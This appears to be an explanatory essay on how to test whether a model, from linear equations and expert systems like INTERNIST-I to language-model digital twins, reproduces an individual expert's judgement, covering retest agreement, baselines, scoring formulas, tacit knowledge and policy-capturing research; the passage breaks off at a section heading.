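# Testing whether a model reproduces a person's judgement, and why tacit knowledge makes the tests hard to pass

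## What it means to test a model of one person's judgement

A model of a person's judgement takes a description of a case and predicts the verdict that person would give. Psychologists built early models as equations that weigh the facts of a case. Engineers wrote others as programs of if-then rules, and researchers now mostly build them by giving a language model a person's interviews, messages or past decisions. A language model that uses such data to answer as a real individual would is called a digital twin. The builders of any of these models have to find out whether its verdicts on new cases match the person's, and several easier achievements can be mistaken for success.

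Suppose a senior reviewer at a research foundation is about to retire. For thirty years she has read grant applications and advised the foundation on whether to fund them, and the foundation would like a model to go on advising as she would have done. She is the target person, the individual whose judgements the model should reproduce. The foundation gives a language model her old reports and a few hours of interviews. A colleague then asks whether the model works. The colleague might be asking whether it is right about which projects deserve money, whether its reports sound like hers, or whether it decides as she would.

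### Being right and sounding right

The foundation asked for behavioural fidelity, which is how closely the model's judgements match the reviewer's on cases the model has not seen, whether or not those judgements are right. Whether they are right depends almost entirely on how the projects turn out. If the reviewer has always underrated young applicants, a model that rates them fairly reproduces her judgement less accurately, even though it is a better reviewer than she was.

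An accurate model is easy to mistake for one that reproduces a person's judgement, because any two accurate judges will often agree. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, calculates how often. If two observers are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of yes-or-no cases. So a model could agree with the reviewer on nine applications in ten simply because both are usually right.

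Surface imitation matches a person's wording, tone or typical opinions but not her way of deciding cases, and it works best on people who do not know her. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built several simulations of one volunteer from more than ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question mixed in with the simulated ones, and ranked them all by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, picked some of the simulations at least as often as the real replies. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years picked the real reply most often. Further training on the messages helped most with everyday chat, where style counts, while looking up old messages helped more with questions about opinions.

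Those scores came from one volunteer and a small language model, so they don't show the limit of current systems. The gap between strangers and friends is more useful. The strangers were mostly judging whether a reply seemed human, a criterion that a convincing fictional character would meet. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) treats this criterion as separate from fidelity to a target person.

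Even when a friend recognises the person in a model's replies, that is evidence only about the replies, and a reply can sound right when the decision behind it is wrong. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to address this problem. It gives a language model a long profile of an invented person, in which the trait being tested is one detail among hundreds, and then sets a task that never mentions the trait. For example, a model playing a vegan orders dinner from a mock restaurant website, and a program checks only whether the order contains meat. The best model passed 84.7% of the tasks. But when the same task was presented as a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program, models acted consistently with the trait in all four only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time.

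Because the people are invented, a pass shows that the model's choice followed a written trait. No real vegan exists who might have picked a different dish from the same menu. The foundation has a real reviewer, so the test has to compare the model's judgements with hers.

### The same person, asked twice

That comparison is complicated because even experts don't always give the same verdict on the same case. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had already compared about seven months earlier, without telling them so. The examiners repeated their decision on 90.0% of the pairs that came from the same finger and 85.9% of the pairs that did not. The changes were concentrated on particular borderline pairs, and most were to "inconclusive". When examiners had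 wrongly ruled out a true match the first time, they repeated the mistake in 30% of cases. A model of one examiner should be expected to reproduce only the mistakes that the examiner repeats.

Ulery and colleagues measured retest agreement, which is how often the target person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. It can vary a good deal between parts of one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. In every myth, the reader divided the text in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Language models doing the same task were so much more consistent that Shvets proposes treating very stable labels as a sign that a supposedly human annotation came from a machine. One reader is weak evidence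 for that proposal, but the result is a useful warning that a model can be too consistent to reproduce a person's judgement well.

For testing, a judgement is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a case. The reviewer might have a 0.8 probability of saying "fund" to a certain application and a 0.2 probability of saying "reject". *Predicting HCH using expert advice*, a post on AI alignment, represents this as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. A good model of the person is another such function whose probabilities are close to H's for any question.

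Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, doubt that a standard like this is usable. On the least demanding reading they consider, a digital twin only has to produce output that the person, or others who know the person, could plausibly recognise as theirs. They don't require the exact answer the person would have given in a given context, because human answers shift with recent conversations and bodily states, and because in most cases nobody could check. They are right about exact answers, but a test can still require more than recognisability. Asking the person the same question twice gives a measure of how their answers shift, and the model's answers can then be checked for similar variation. Brunet reaches this standard for the long run, arguing that a clone should match the distribution of a person's possible responses,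 so its responses may differ from the original's in the ways that hers could have varied.

### Unseen cases and cheap guesses

The foundation should test its model on applications whose verdicts it has not given the model. A flexible model can memorise the verdicts it was given and still have no basis for judging the next application. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes the standard remedy of splitting the data, fitting the model on one part and measuring its errors on the other. A held-out case is one that the builders did not use at all in making the model.

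The material given to a language model may already contain answers to the test. If the reviewer discussed an application in her interviews, for example, the transcript may include her verdict. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 Americans from interviews and surveys, and removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interviewer's questions.

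A score on held-out cases also needs a baseline for comparison. If the reviewer rejects 70% of applications, a program that rejects everything agrees with her 70% of the time. That program is a generic baseline, meaning that it uses no information specific to the target person. Another generic baseline is the same language model's verdict without any information about her. The cases that matter most, called discriminating cases, are those where her judgement differs from the baseline's. A related check, the swap test, measures whether the model of this reviewer predicts her judgements better than a model of her colleague does.

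Group results cannot show whether a model reproduces one person's judgement. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that if a set of simulated answers matched a population perfectly, reassigning those answers to people at random would leave every average unchanged, even though the predictions about individuals would then be worthless.

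### Three ways to score agreement

Raw agreement is the simplest measure:

raw agreement = held-out cases where model and person give the same answer ÷ all held-out cases

Since the person does not fully agree with herself, many researchers divide by her retest agreement:

normalised accuracy = model agreement ÷ retest agreement

Wang and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 71.7% for the digital twins built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. The participants' own retest figure was 81.72%, so the normalised accuracy comes to about 87.7%. (In that dataset a yes-or-no answer either matches or doesn't, while a numerical answer earns partial credit for being close.)

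Normalised accuracy can mislead because a method that has learned nothing about a person's judgement can still score well above zero. Suppose the reviewer's retest agreement is 85%, a program that rejects everything scores 70%, and the model scores 76%. The model's normalised accuracy is 76 ÷ 85, or 89%, but the program that rejects everything gets 82%. Real surveys have this problem too. Park and colleagues found that predicting the sample's most common answer for everybody scored 59.3% against a retest agreement of 79.5%, so a method that cannot tell one person from another gets a normalised accuracy of about 75%.

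Subtracting the baseline from both figures fixes this:

share of the gap closed = (model − baseline) ÷ (retest − baseline)

For the foundation's model, the share of the gap closed is (76 − 70) ÷ (85 − 70), or 40%. A model no better than the simple guess now scores zero. Liang describes a similar measure in economics, the "completeness" of a theory, which is the fraction of the gap in error between a naive prediction and the best possible one that the theory closes. If error is one minus agreement, the two formulas have the same form, but completeness sets the top of the scale at the best achievable prediction, and the share of the gap closed sets it at the person's agreement with herself, which is a different number.

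### Why retest agreement is not a strict ceiling

It is tempting to think that no model could predict the reviewer better than she predicts herself. A short calculation shows otherwise. Suppose that on a given kind of application she answers A with probability q, independently each time, and otherwise answers B. Her two answers match if both are A or both are B, so

retest agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

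If a model always predicts A, it is right whenever she says A, so its agreement with her is q. For q = 0.8, her retest agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, while the model's agreement with her is 0.80. Its normalised accuracy is therefore 0.80/0.68, or 118%.

| Probability q that she answers A | Retest agreement | Agreement of a model that always says A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
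| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is because a retest compares two noisy answers, while the model adds no noise. The difference between the last two columns is (2q − 1)(1 − q), which is never negative for q between one half and one, and is largest, at 12.5 points, when q is 0.75. The same holds with more than two possible answers, because retest agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities, which can never exceed the largest single probability.

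Correlations behave similarly. In classical test theory, a test's scores correlate with the underlying true scores at the square root of the test's reliability (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, 2026). If a person's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.64, a model that captured only the stable part of those ratings could correlate with either set at 0.80.

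How far a model can exceed retest agreement depends on how the person's inconsistency is spread across cases. A reviewer who is perfectly consistent on half her cases and chooses between two verdicts at random on the other half has a retest agreement of 0.75, and no model can be expected to match her more often than that. A reviewer who wavers slightly on every case, giving her usual verdict with probability q of about 0.85, also has a retest agreement of about 0.75, but a model could reach 0.85. The fingerprint examiners look more like the first reviewer, because their changes clustered on borderline pairs. To tell which pattern a person follows, a tester has to give her the same cases more than twice, and even then her answers may not be independent. If she remembers her earlier verdicts, retest agreement overstates how settled her judgement is, and if her views have changed between tests,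 it understates her consistency on any one day.

If judgement is defined as a distribution, scoring by raw agreement can penalise a model that reproduces it perfectly. A model that copied the reviewer perfectly, choosing A at random 80% of the time, would agree with her only 68% of the time, whereas a model that always chose A would agree 80% of the time. One way round this is to ask the model for probabilities and score those. Park and colleagues did so for 200 of their participants with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (lower is better). Here a model that gives A a probability of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 expected for a model that gives A a probability of 100%.

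### What the reviewer cannot write down

The foundation could ask the reviewer for her rules, which might let it skip most of this. She could probably name some cues, meaning features of a case that a judge may use in deciding it, such as a vague budget or a plan that depends on one untried instrument. It is unclear whether her list would let somebody else decide as she does, and philosophers have argued about the general question since the 1940s.

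Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his arguments. One is that if acting intelligently always required considering a proposition first, nobody could ever start, because people can also consider a proposition well or badly, so they would have to consider another one before it. Another is that telling a stupid player truths, however many, won't make him clever, since procedures, in Ryle's words, "can only be inculcated".

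Later philosophers known as intellectualists reply that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". They say using knowledge doesn't require contemplating it first, so the regress never begins. They have more trouble explaining the person who watches a swimmer, learns truly that "that is a way in which you could swim too", and would still drown. Many of them answer that the swimmer knows the same fact in a special practical way, which critics find obscure. A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that someone can know the relevant truths and still be unable to do the thing. So a model's ability to recite the reviewer's rules is poor evidence that it decides as she would.

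In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) described this from the skilled person's point of view: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle without being able to say how he kept his balance because, on his account, we rely on such particulars while attending to something else. His later book *The Tacit Dimension* begins from the claim that "we can know more than we can tell", though the blog post *Tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that it is hard to say exactly what this means. Here, tacit knowledge means knowledge that shows in what a person does but that the person has not stated, and perhaps cannot state. If the reviewer has any, it is missing from her interviews, and any trace it has left is in her verdicts.

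### Who wants such models

Survey researchers want models of individual people because surveying people is slow and expensive. Park and colleagues list uses such as piloting a questionnaire or a policy before trying it on anyone, and estimating how people might react to a sudden event before real data exist. They paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys, which makes sense mainly if the resulting simulation can answer many later questions.

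Employers want to keep the judgement of people who leave, or to apply one person's judgement to more work than that person has time for. Annoni and colleagues describe related proposals, including digital twins of psychological counsellors, digital twins for military planning and a "personalized patient preference predictor" that would infer which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. The predictor is hard to test when it is used, because the patient cannot say whether its answer is right.

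Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, would like to clone behaviour directly. One proposal would have a thousand volunteers wear cameras for most of their waking hours for up to five years, and train a model to predict what each of them does next. The hope is that the model would generalise to new situations more like a person than a model trained on web text does. Paul Christiano's "Humans Consulting HCH" (HCH stands for the title itself) is more ambitious. It describes a man, Hugh, who can put questions to a machine while he thinks. The machine answers as Hugh would if he had the machine too, so Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offers this as a way to specify a person's enlightened judgement. Nobody can run it as described, but a version that could be built would replace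 each copy with a prediction of Hugh, and would be only as faithful to him as those predictions.

Even good predictions may not be enough for that. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* shows that a model can make a reasonable prediction for each answer and still get the combination wrong. In the foundation's case, suppose the model can predict that the reviewer would fund exactly one of two rival applications, but not which one. Giving each a 50% chance is sensible. But if the foundation samples the two verdicts independently, it will fund both projects a quarter of the time and neither project another quarter of the time.

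## Clinical psychologists and the linear models fitted to their diagnoses

An analyst can try to infer the reviewer's rules from her verdicts, even if she cannot state them. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested that linear models could show "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists took up the idea in the 1950s, as Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

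Psychologists call the method policy capturing. An analyst describes each case in a set using the same few numerical cues, and the judge rates every case. A regression then finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the cues match the judge's ratings as closely as possible. These weights are the judge's captured policy. To predict how the judge will rate a new case, the analyst puts its cues into the equation. The procedure doesn't use the right answers, so it works even when nobody knows them.

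Suppose the foundation's reviewer rates eight applications from 0 to 10, and the analyst scores each one on two cues: whether the research plan is strong and whether the budget is clear.

| Research plan | Budget | Her ratings of two such applications | Equation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Vague | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Weak | Clear | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| Strong | Vague | 5 and 6 | 6 |
| Strong | Clear | 8 and 9 | 8 |

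Her ratings average 7 for strong plans and 3 for weak ones, so a strong plan is worth 4 points. They average 6 for clear budgets and 4 for vague ones, so a clear budget is worth 2. Since every combination appears equally often, the regression gives exactly these weights:

predicted rating = 2 + 4 (if the plan is strong) + 2 (if the budget is clear)

The predictions correlate with her ratings at 0.95, so the equation accounts for 91% of the variance. Yet it leaves out one of her rules. A clear budget raises her average rating by 3 points when the plan is strong but by only 1 when the plan is weak, and the equation adds 2 either way. Psychologists call such a rule configural because the effect of one cue depends on another. This rule accounts for half of the remaining variance. The other half comes from her giving different ratings to applications with identical cues. She may have been inconsistent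 or noticed something that the analyst didn't score.

Dawes recommends having 15 or 20 cases per cue before trusting fitted weights over equal weights. With a dozen cues, the reviewer would have to rate about 200 applications.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 profiles

The best-known test of such equations is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). It reanalysed ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience. Each of them rated the same 861 profiles from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire scored on several scales. Seven American hospitals and clinics had diagnosed the patients as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The clinicians saw only the 11 scale scores in each profile and rated it on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

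Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed it needed configural reading, in which the meaning of one score depends on the others. If they were right, adding up separate scores should have been a very poor substitute for an expert. Goldberg fitted one equation to each clinician's ratings, with a weight for each of the 11 scales.

The equations correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.77 on average, accounting for about 59% of the variance. Goldberg calculated this correlation on the same profiles he had used to fit the equations, but overfitting can explain very little of it because each equation had only 11 weights to fit to 861 ratings.

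Whether 0.77 is good depends on how consistent the clinicians were. Citing ten years of similar research, Goldberg writes that a linear equation's correlation with a judge's ratings can often be about as high as the judge's own reliability. Reliability is not a strict ceiling, so an equation that matches it can still miss part of what the judge does consistently. If a clinician's ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.77, then 77% of the variance in them would be stable. An equation that also correlated with them at 0.77 would capture 59%, missing 18% that the clinician repeats. Goldberg gives no retest figures for these 29 clinicians, so we don't know how much of the variance the equation missed was noise and how much was consistent judgement.

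His main question was whether the equations were more accurate than the clinicians, so he compared both with the hospitals' diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Linear equation fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Formula that adds three scales and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Equation fitted to that average | 0.33 |
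| Typical clinician's equation | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

For 86% of the clinicians, the equation fitted to their ratings was more accurate than they were. Goldberg then tested the equations on profiles he hadn't used to build them. The figure was still 86% when he built them from half the profiles, and it fell only to 72% when he built them from a tenth, or about 86 cases.

This cross-validation tested the equations on new cases but scored them against the patients' actual diagnoses. Goldberg does not report how well the equations predicted the clinicians' own ratings of the held-out profiles, which is needed to test behavioural fidelity. He also reports no swap test.

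### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

An equation fitted only to a clinician's ratings contains no knowledge of psychosis that the clinician lacks, but it has the advantage of consistency. Goldberg points out that boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction make a clinician rate the same profile differently on different days. These fluctuations are unrelated to the patient, so they can only lower the ratings' correlation with the diagnosis. Regression averages out the fluctuations by estimating the clinician's usual weights from hundreds of ratings, and the equation then applies those weights the same way every time. Replacing judges with equations fitted to their own ratings is called judgemental bootstrapping.

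If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when the fluctuations are removed in some other way. Averaging the ratings of 29 people removes most of the fluctuations, and Goldberg found that the equation fitted to the average was slightly less accurate than the average itself.

Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of how faithfully a model reproduces a clinician's judgement. A perfect copy of the typical clinician, including the clinician's inconsistency, would correlate with the diagnoses at 0.28. The equation reaches 0.31 because it differs from the clinician in one respect, its consistency. The five-scale formula reaches 0.44, and it isn't a model of any clinician.

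### What the equation leaves over

Some of the 41% of variance that Goldberg's equations missed may have been skill. A formula known as the lens model equation helps to separate skill from noise. It comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of judgement, in which people see the world through a lens of imperfect cues. An analyst fits one linear equation that predicts the true outcome from the cues and another that predicts the judge's rating from the same cues. Then

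r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

where

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the ratings and the true outcomes;
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the equation fitted to them, and shows how predictable the world is from these cues;
- R_s is the correlation between the ratings and the equation fitted to them, and shows how well a linear policy describes the judge;
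- G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and shows how well the judge's weights match the ones that work;
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, a residual being what is left of a rating or an outcome after subtracting its equation's prediction.

The judge's equation, used alone, has an accuracy of G·R_e. When C is zero, the judge's accuracy is G·R_e·R_s, and R_s cannot be more than one. So a judge whose linear policy has any validity can beat the equation only if C is positive and large enough to make up for the judge's inconsistency.

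For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. The first term is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05, which together give the clinician's accuracy of 0.28 after rounding. Replacing the clinician with the equation adds about 0.07 to accuracy by removing inconsistency but loses the useful 0.05 from the second term, so the equation is slightly more accurate overall.

A positive C is evidence of skill that the clinician's equation does not capture. It means that when a clinician rated a profile as more psychotic than that equation predicted, the patient also tended to be more likely to be psychotic than the best linear equation predicted. Random inconsistency in the ratings could not produce this pattern, because it is unrelated to the patients. The clinician must have responded to a particular combination of scores, to a curved relationship or, in tasks where the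 judge sees more than the analyst has scored, to a cue missing from the equation.

A C near zero is harder to interpret. Pure noise would produce it, and so would a consistent habit unrelated to the truth. For example, if the analyst leaves out applicants' ages, the reviewer's tendency to underrate young applicants goes into the residual. If age doesn't affect how projects turn out, that tendency adds nothing to C, although a faithful model would have to reproduce it. Noise in the ratings also lowers C when there is real skill. In Goldberg's data, C rose from 0.08 for the typical clinician to 0.13 for the average of all 29, as one would expect if the clinicians shared some unmodelled skill that individual inconsistency had partly hidden.

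A more direct check of fidelity is to have the judge rate the same cases twice and correlate the model's residuals from the two occasions. Random wavering wouldn't repeat, so a positive correlation points to a habit the model has missed, whether or not that habit makes the judge more accurate.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) has the largest collection of C values here, pooled from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. (The 2008 journal version has 249 tasks.) C averaged 0.05 and its median was zero, which makes the residuals look like noise, but Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many experimental papers that gave no value for C. They considered this reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with novices, who had little chance to show unstated skill.

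C was higher for experts, averaging 0.17 in the 27 tasks with expert judges against 0.03 in the 200 tasks with novices. It was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when experimenters supplied them (0.03), which suggests that the judges were using information missing from the equations. On average, an equation beat a novice's accuracy by 0.11 and an expert's by only 0.01. The experts and novices worked on different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. But the foundation's reviewer is an expert who picks out her own cues from long documents, and an equation seems to miss the most under those conditions.

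C also depends on how the analyst scales the cues. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their equations 72%, so the officers seemed to have some skill that a linear model could not capture. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and refitted the equations. Of the new equations, 72% were more accurate than the officers they modelled. Some of the officers' apparent advantage had come from the poor scaling of the ratios in the original regressions.

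### A good fit to almost any judge

In 1960, the psychologist Paul Hoffman called linear models like these "paramorphic" representations of a judge, meaning that they can simulate the results of a person's thinking without describing the steps. A correlation of 0.77 therefore does not show that the clinicians were adding up weighted scores in their heads.

Linear equations fit a judge's ratings well for reasons that have little to do with the judge. Dawes, who had worked on the question with Bernard Corrigan in 1974, explains that it is enough for each cue to always affect the rating in the same direction. If a stronger plan always counts in an application's favour, whatever the other cues are, a linear equation will come close to the judge's ratings even if the true relationship is curved. In most professional judgements, people choose and score the cues so that this condition holds.

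Goldberg cites an experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, who invented a configural rule for scoring shapes by size, form and colour and trained people on all 180 combinations. By the end, one person's answers correlated with the correct scores at 0.84. A linear equation fitted to those answers correlated with the correct scores at 0.89, even though the rule was deliberately not linear. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two working stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 published factors. Using a statistical technique that measures interactions between cues, he found substantial configural processing in both brokers.

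A linear model's weights can be badly wrong without much harm to its fit. Suppose one reviewer counts the plan twice as heavily as the budget and a colleague does the reverse. If the two cues are unrelated and vary equally, the reviewers' weighted sums still correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as the quality of plans and budgets might, the sums correlate at 0.93. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges. Weights chosen without reference to the judge can also work in practice. When Dawes predicted how professors would later rate graduate students, an equal weighting of test scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity correlated with the ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements.

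An equation fitted to a reviewer's ratings should therefore be compared with a demanding generic baseline. An equation that gives every cue equal weight, with the obvious sign, might predict most of the ratings. If the fitted equation does only slightly better, it has captured mainly what any sensible reviewer would do. Cases where the cues conflict, such as a brilliant plan with a hopeless budget, are most likely to distinguish the two equations.

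The equation also depends on human expertise for its inputs. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings failed to predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did. The doctors knew which features to look for but were poor at combining them. Policy capturing replaces only the combining, so somebody would still have to read each application and decide whether the plan was strong.

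### The weights that judges say they use

The equation gives a weight for each cue, so researchers can compare these weights with the ones judges think they use. Researchers usually ask the judge to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reviews about two decades of these comparisons and finds that judges' self-knowledge is moderate on average and very uneven. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had already described the typical error in their 1971 review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. People overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the few that matter most to their judgements. In one study that Harries covers, 98% of participants reported using all four available cues, but the regressions showed that only 26% did.

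In several studies, researchers predicted a judge's ratings of new cases with two equations, one using the judge's stated weights and the other using the fitted weights. The fitted weights predicted the ratings better. Stated weights usually did better than equal weights, which means that judges know something about their own policies, but in one study of physicians assessing arthritis, equal weights did better than stated weights for 49 of 89 participants.

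These results may understate how well the judges know their own policies. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes every such study as a comparison of two attempts to recover a policy, one by regression and one by asking the judge. A mismatch could come from a fault in either. The regression might miss a configural rule that the judge has described correctly, or the judge might know the policy but be bad at expressing it by dividing up 100 points.

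In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) tried to avoid the second problem by testing recognition. Students rated possible room-mates, and the researchers later showed them everybody's policies and asked them to find their own. They succeeded far more often than chance, as had students in an earlier study by the same pair. If people can recognise weights that they could not have produced, asking them to state their weights underestimates what they know.

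Harries tried the same thing with British general practitioners, who had judged how likely they were to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. About ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights and chose three that might be their own. A doctor who guessed would include the right chart a quarter of the time. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors included their own chart, and for migraine prevention, 12 of 30 did. Both results are better than chance, though only seven doctors put their own cholesterol chart first.

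Recognition is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a doctor who remembers one unusual feature, such as caring a great deal about smoking, can find the right chart without knowing the other weights. Doctors may also choose the chart that looks most like good practice, and those whose weights happen to resemble it will then be right. Harries found that the doctors who recognised their fitted policies had not been significantly better than the others at stating them. They were also no better at recognising the weights they had stated than the weights from the regression.

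In a second study of the doctors, Harries hid the facts about each patient and recorded which ones 30 doctors chose to reveal before deciding. The weights the doctors had stated were closer to how often they looked at each fact than to how much it changed their decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) concludes that doctors may know what they attend to rather than what influences them. If the foundation's reviewer is similar, a model that followed her stated priorities would give too much weight to facts that she always checks but that rarely change her mind.

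## Experts asked for their rules: INTERNIST-I, Campbell's soup cookers and mathematics tutors

Fitting an equation to a reviewer's ratings requires only the ratings, but the engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s also wanted the expert's reasoning, and they got it largely by asking. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define such a system as a program that solves problems by applying substantial knowledge of a specific area. One part of the program stores the knowledge, often as if-then rules, and another applies it to new cases.

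Two of these systems each drew heavily on one person's knowledge. The physician Jack Myers supplied much of the medical knowledge in INTERNIST-I, which diagnosed patients. Campbell Soup's system for advising on cooker faults relied on Aldo Cimino, who was about to retire after 44 years. Campbell had much the same problem as the foundation has with its reviewer.

### From a physician's knowledge to a score

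Myers, a professor of medicine at the University of Pittsburgh, worked with the computer scientist Harry Pople to put some of his diagnostic skill into a computer. They aimed to cover all of internal medicine, so Myers and his student assistants studied the major diseases one at a time and wrote a profile of each. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, report more than 500 profiles, which took 15 person-years of work. The team also used published research and consulted other clinicians, so the profiles contain more than Myers's own judgement.

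A profile lists the findings that can occur with a disease and gives each one two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has an import, from 1 to 5, which is how important it is to explain the finding, whatever the disease. The medical literature rarely contained real figures for any of these, so the team reviewed what was known and chose the numbers by judgement.

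To diagnose a patient, the program gives every candidate disease a score. It adds points for the findings that the disease explains, and subtracts points for expected findings that are absent and for findings that the disease leaves unexplained. Here is how it would score alcoholic hepatitis for an invented patient, using the real profile:

| Finding | Value in the knowledge base | Points |
|---|---|---|
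| Recent drinking | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tenderness in the upper right abdomen | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| No loss of appetite, although most patients have it | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| A minor finding that the disease does not explain | Import 2 | −6 |

The total is 4, but the program uses only the disease's lead over its competitors. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. The program selects the leading disease when that disease is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor or has no competitor. Otherwise it prompts the user for more findings. After selecting a disease, it sets aside the findings that disease can explain and repeats the process on the rest, so it can find several illnesses in one patient.

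Some of these strategies, such as diagnosis by exclusion, imitate what physicians do, but the points do not. Miller and colleagues call the algorithms simple and ad hoc.

### Nineteen difficult cases

Miller and colleagues tested the program on cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In each one, a physician discusses a difficult patient from Massachusetts General Hospital before learning what the pathologists found. The team had used hundreds of other cases to improve the program, so it chose a year whose cases the program had never analysed, and it did not change the knowledge base during the test. The team looked at 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base.

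Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses between them. The program received only the findings the discussant had seen. A definitive diagnosis is a conclusion that the patient has the disease, and a tentative one puts the disease at the top of an unresolved list.

| Result | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
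| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program therefore found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. Its most common error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can contribute to that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

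These counts measure correct diagnosis. To measure behavioural fidelity, the team would have had to get Myers's own diagnoses of the same 19 patients from the same findings and check whether the program named the same diseases, including the wrong ones.

Even shared mistakes may not show that a program reproduces an expert's judgement. INTERNIST-I made five wrong definitive diagnoses, and in four of those cases the discussant also made a wrong diagnosis. If Myers had been the discussant, this might have looked like evidence that the program had reproduced his habits. But the program was not modelled on those discussants, so the overlap is probably because some cases mislead almost everybody.

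The team's development method also favoured accuracy over fidelity to Myers's judgement. Whenever a practice case exposed a poor number in a profile, correcting it improved the program's diagnoses. If the number had matched what Myers believed, the correction also made the program less like him.

### Forty-four years of soup

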